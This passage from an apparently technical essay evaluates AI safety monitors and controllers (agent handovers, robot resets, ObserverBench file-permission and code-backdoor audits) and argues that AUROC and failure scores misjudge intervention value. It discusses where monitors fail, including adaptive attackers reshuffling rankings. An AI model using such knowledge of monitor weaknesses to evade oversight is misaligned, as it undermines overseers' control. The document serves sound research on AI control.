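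Their most informative test kept the input features, the learning algorithm and the method of choosing thresholds the same. Only the quantity that the score was trained to predict changed:

| Quantity predicted | Mean regret over 26 runs |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| Utility if the agent continues | 0.451 |
| Gain from a handover | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 |
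| Utility of a handover | 0.094 |

The controller with the lowest regret, 0.069, predicted the agent's and the expert's utilities separately. Predicting only the gain did worse because the controller could also quit. The gain can be near zero when the agent and the expert would both succeed or when both would fail, and quitting makes sense only if both would fail.

Recalibration could not fix the failure score. When the score was above 0.7, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, and the two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale. Any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves these cases mixed. On another score, the agent's stated confidence, Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve) cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression (fitted with the PAV algorithm) creates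 ties between scores, and it raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

Zhang and colleagues then tested controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handover. The controller trained on the outcomes of the different options handed over 35% of tasks and had a 45% success rate across all tasks. The controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48% and had a 37% success rate. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

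The better controller's mean utility was 0.020, compared with −0.146 for the failure-based one. But quitting every task after one step would have scored −0.010, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the small difference of 0.030 between that and the better controller. They also can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times.

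The strong results come mainly from ALFWorld. Regret fell by 0.396 there, compared with 0.076 on simulated science experiments, 0.029 on school mathematics and 0.019 on factual questions, and the interval for factual questions included zero. The results also depended on the quality of the expert. When the expert stopped after two or three steps, scores trained on a single handover outcome did worse on average than the failure score, and only the controller that predicted both utilities still beat the failure score.

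Zhang and colleagues also identify a case in which the failure probability is enough to decide whether to check. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, and a check deducts 0.1 and always produces the correct answer. At failure probability p, continuing earns 1 − 1.5p points on average and checking earns 0.9, so the controller should check whenever p is above 1/15. This is the weather services' C/L rule with C = 0.1 and L = 1.5.

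### RESCUE and the cost of resetting a robot

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, evaluated monitors for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, they saved the complete state of the robot and its control model every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored these states and tried two responses several times each. The robot either continued its task or followed a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes released its object, backed away and then resumed the task. The experiment produced 128,340 simulated runs from these states.

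Whether a failed run could have been saved depended on the response. A run counted as savable if it contained a point from which the response had at least a 50% chance of success. Of 66 failed runs by one control model, 14 were savable by continuing, and 34 were savable when the scripted recovery was also available. But for a deliberately weakened version of the model, 51 of 87 failed runs were savable by continuing and only 41 with the scripted recovery.

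Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the cost of a third response, stopping and resetting the robot, without simulating it. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. They then evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test condition on five detection and timing measures, including three versions of AUROC. Of the 75 results, 61 were favorable to the monitor. However, none of the 15 combinations was shown to have a lower cost than never intervening.

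Part of the discrepancy comes from the test data. Every failed run timed out at 220 steps, so the number of steps in a complete run alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. One monitor, which counted the steps since the robot last moved noticeably, had an AUROC of 0.979 over complete runs and 0.637 over their early part.

The rest comes from the price of a false alarm. For the same monitor on one of the two main conditions, the figures were:

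| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% |
| Failures detected | 88% |
| Saving from stopping a failed run early | 0.09 resets |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1.24 resets |
| False positive rate at which the monitor breaks even | 1.0% |
| Actual false positive rate | 7.25% |

The loss from a false alarm is one reset plus 0.30 for completing the task from the start, minus 0.06 for the part of the interrupted run that the robot no longer has to perform. A false alarm is therefore about 14 times as bad as a miss, which gives θ ≈ 0.93. At this θ, more than 93% of alarms have to be correct, but only about 66% were. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would need a false positive rate of about 3% or less.

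When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the monitors' excess cost fell by factors of 3 to 13. On the main conditions, the results still did not establish an advantage over never intervening. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the test data. With the weakened control model, which failed more often, one monitor did cost less than never intervening in three of six held-out tests.

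These results depend on assumed losses, and a missed failure in the simulator only wasted time. The monitor in the table would break even if each unstopped failure also did damage worth about 0.6 resets and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent that damage. *RESCUE* is therefore weak evidence against monitors for rare and serious harms, where θ is usually close to 0, though it does give good reason to think that a high AUROC doesn't justify resetting a robot.

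### ObserverBench and unequal harms

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested what happens when some misses are worse than others. In one task, an assistant received requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, and half of the requests exceeded the user's permission. The system blocked the 10% of requests with the highest scores and escalated the next 10%. A probe separated permitted from unauthorised requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its mean loss was 3.33.

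Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the operation lowered AUROC to 0.954, because some permitted requests now outranked unauthorised ones. The loss still fell to 2.16, because unauthorised deletions moved ahead of unauthorised reads. The system could respond to only a fifth of requests, too few to stop every unauthorised one, so the order of the violations affected the loss.

Another task asked monitors to find working backdoors in computer programs. Here every missed backdoor counted the same. With backdoors in 1% of programs and audits of 2%, two monitors built on the model Gemma 2 compared as follows:

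| Monitor | AUROC | Backdoors missed, out of about 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma prompted for a suspicion score | 0.893 | 10.8 |
| Probe on features extracted from Gemma's activations | 0.870 | 9.1 |

The reversal may not hold in a given batch of programs. Across 2,000 resampled batches, the prompted monitor missed 1.7 more backdoors on average, but the middle 95% of differences ran from 2 fewer to 6 more. Erramilli found a similar reversal between two other monitors when the model was Qwen3.5.

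Every audit of a backdoored program counted as a success, so neither unequal harm nor ineffective intervention can explain the backdoor result. The cause is the familiar mismatch between AUROC and a fixed review quota. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew how the monitor worked might change the ranking again.

### Is a better cost model enough?

Someone who favours comparing monitors at every θ could reply that these studies only show a need to account for costs more accurately. *RESCUE* supports this reply, since θ ≈ 0.93 explains why never intervening was so hard to beat. The file-permission task does too, because weighting each miss by its severity fixes most of the problem.

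Elementary scores also exist for quantities such as inflation, so the theory already allows for the change. Ehm and colleagues describe an investor who pays θ for an uncertain revenue y and invests when the forecast revenue is above θ. A wrong decision costs |y − θ|, which *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) calls economic regret.

For a safety monitor, y becomes the harm that intervening would avert, and θ becomes the cost of intervening, both in dollars. If the monitor forecasts that a $50 intervention will avert $72 of harm, but the intervention averts only $20, the regret is $30. When monitor A intervenes and monitor B does not, their scores differ by θ − y, as they did for yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator can therefore still draw Murphy curves and check for dominance in finitely many steps.

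Related fields already compare rankings by their benefit at every cutoff. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) defines a curve that shows, for each share of people treated, how much more the highest-ranked people benefit than the average person. Its horizontal axis is the share treated instead of the cost ratio, so the curve is well suited to quotas.

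The benefit y is hard to measure because it is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which occurs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that this benefit is much harder to estimate than risk and that past data can't be used to evaluate it. But because θ − y is linear in y, an evaluator needs only an estimate of the average benefit over the actions on which two monitors disagree, not the exact benefit for each action. A deployer could intervene on a random half of those actions and compare the harm in the two halves. This might be acceptable for needless file deletions but not for requests for help with biological weapons, which would have to be tested in simulation.

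Even with randomised data, predicting benefit may not work better than predicting risk. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two using data from five randomised trials on subjects such as job training, headaches and class sizes. Choosing people by expected benefit worked much better than choosing them by risk when the model could estimate benefits accurately, which Sharma and Wilder simulated by giving it part of the outcome data in advance. In most of the trials, the data normally available were not good enough to estimate benefits that accurately.

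The reply is therefore mathematically correct when the only choice is whether to make one particular intervention. It doesn't cover Zhang and colleagues' controllers, which had three options and needed more than one forecast. It also makes the evaluator's measurement problem harder.

### What survives of forecast dominance

Suppose monitor A dominates monitor B in forecasting danger. How much this is worth depends on which assumption fails:

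| Departure from the assumptions | Does A's dominance still hold? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening works with the same probability e on every dangerous action | Yes | Murphy curves read at θ/e |
| Harm or effectiveness varies, but is unrelated to which dangerous actions each monitor catches | Yes, on average | Average harm averted per catch |
| Harm or effectiveness is related to which actions each monitor catches | Not necessarily | Forecasts and measurements of harm averted |
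| The cost of intervening varies between actions | Not necessarily | The cost of each disputed intervention |
| The deployer has more than two options | Not necessarily | A forecast of the value of each option |
| An intervention changes later actions | Not necessarily | Tests with the monitor in operation |

The first row follows from the same calculation as before. An unnecessary intervention costs C, and a miss gives up a net saving of eL − C. These add up to eL, so the loss is a rescaled elementary score at C/(eL), or θ/e. The curves in the worked comparison crossed at 0.1125, so if interventions work half the time, monitor B is better only when an intervention costs less than about 5.6% of the harm.

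A monitor whose verdicts dominate another's can still prevent less harm if too many of its alarms come late. Suppose an early monitor flags 60 of 100 dangerous actions, 50 of them in time to prevent the harm, and a late monitor flags 80, but only 30 in time. Both raise 100 false alarms. The late monitor has higher recall at the same false positive rate, so its yes-or-no verdicts dominate. But if every alarm leads to an intervention, and each intervention does 5% as much harm as a dangerous action, the early monitor prevents a net harm equal to 50 − 8 = 42 dangerous actions and the late one only 30 − 9 = 21.

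Blackwell's order has the same limit if it concerns only information about danger, since one monitor can provide more information than another about danger but less about whether an intervention would work. The argument from nested information is more robust. If one monitor has all the information another has and makes ideal forecasts of the value of every option, its deployer can do at least as well in each decision, however many options there are.

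Comparing monitors on recorded actions cannot guarantee the last row of the table. Vasudev and colleagues found that nearly all the runs spoiled by their interventions went wrong after an intervention at one of the first two steps. An agent that already had the right answer would often abandon it and start searching, which triggered further alarms. It frequently failed to recover, even with many steps left. They recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor before deploying it. Such a pilot can reveal large losses like MiniMax's, but it would contain few or no examples of the rare dangers that many safety monitors are meant to stop.
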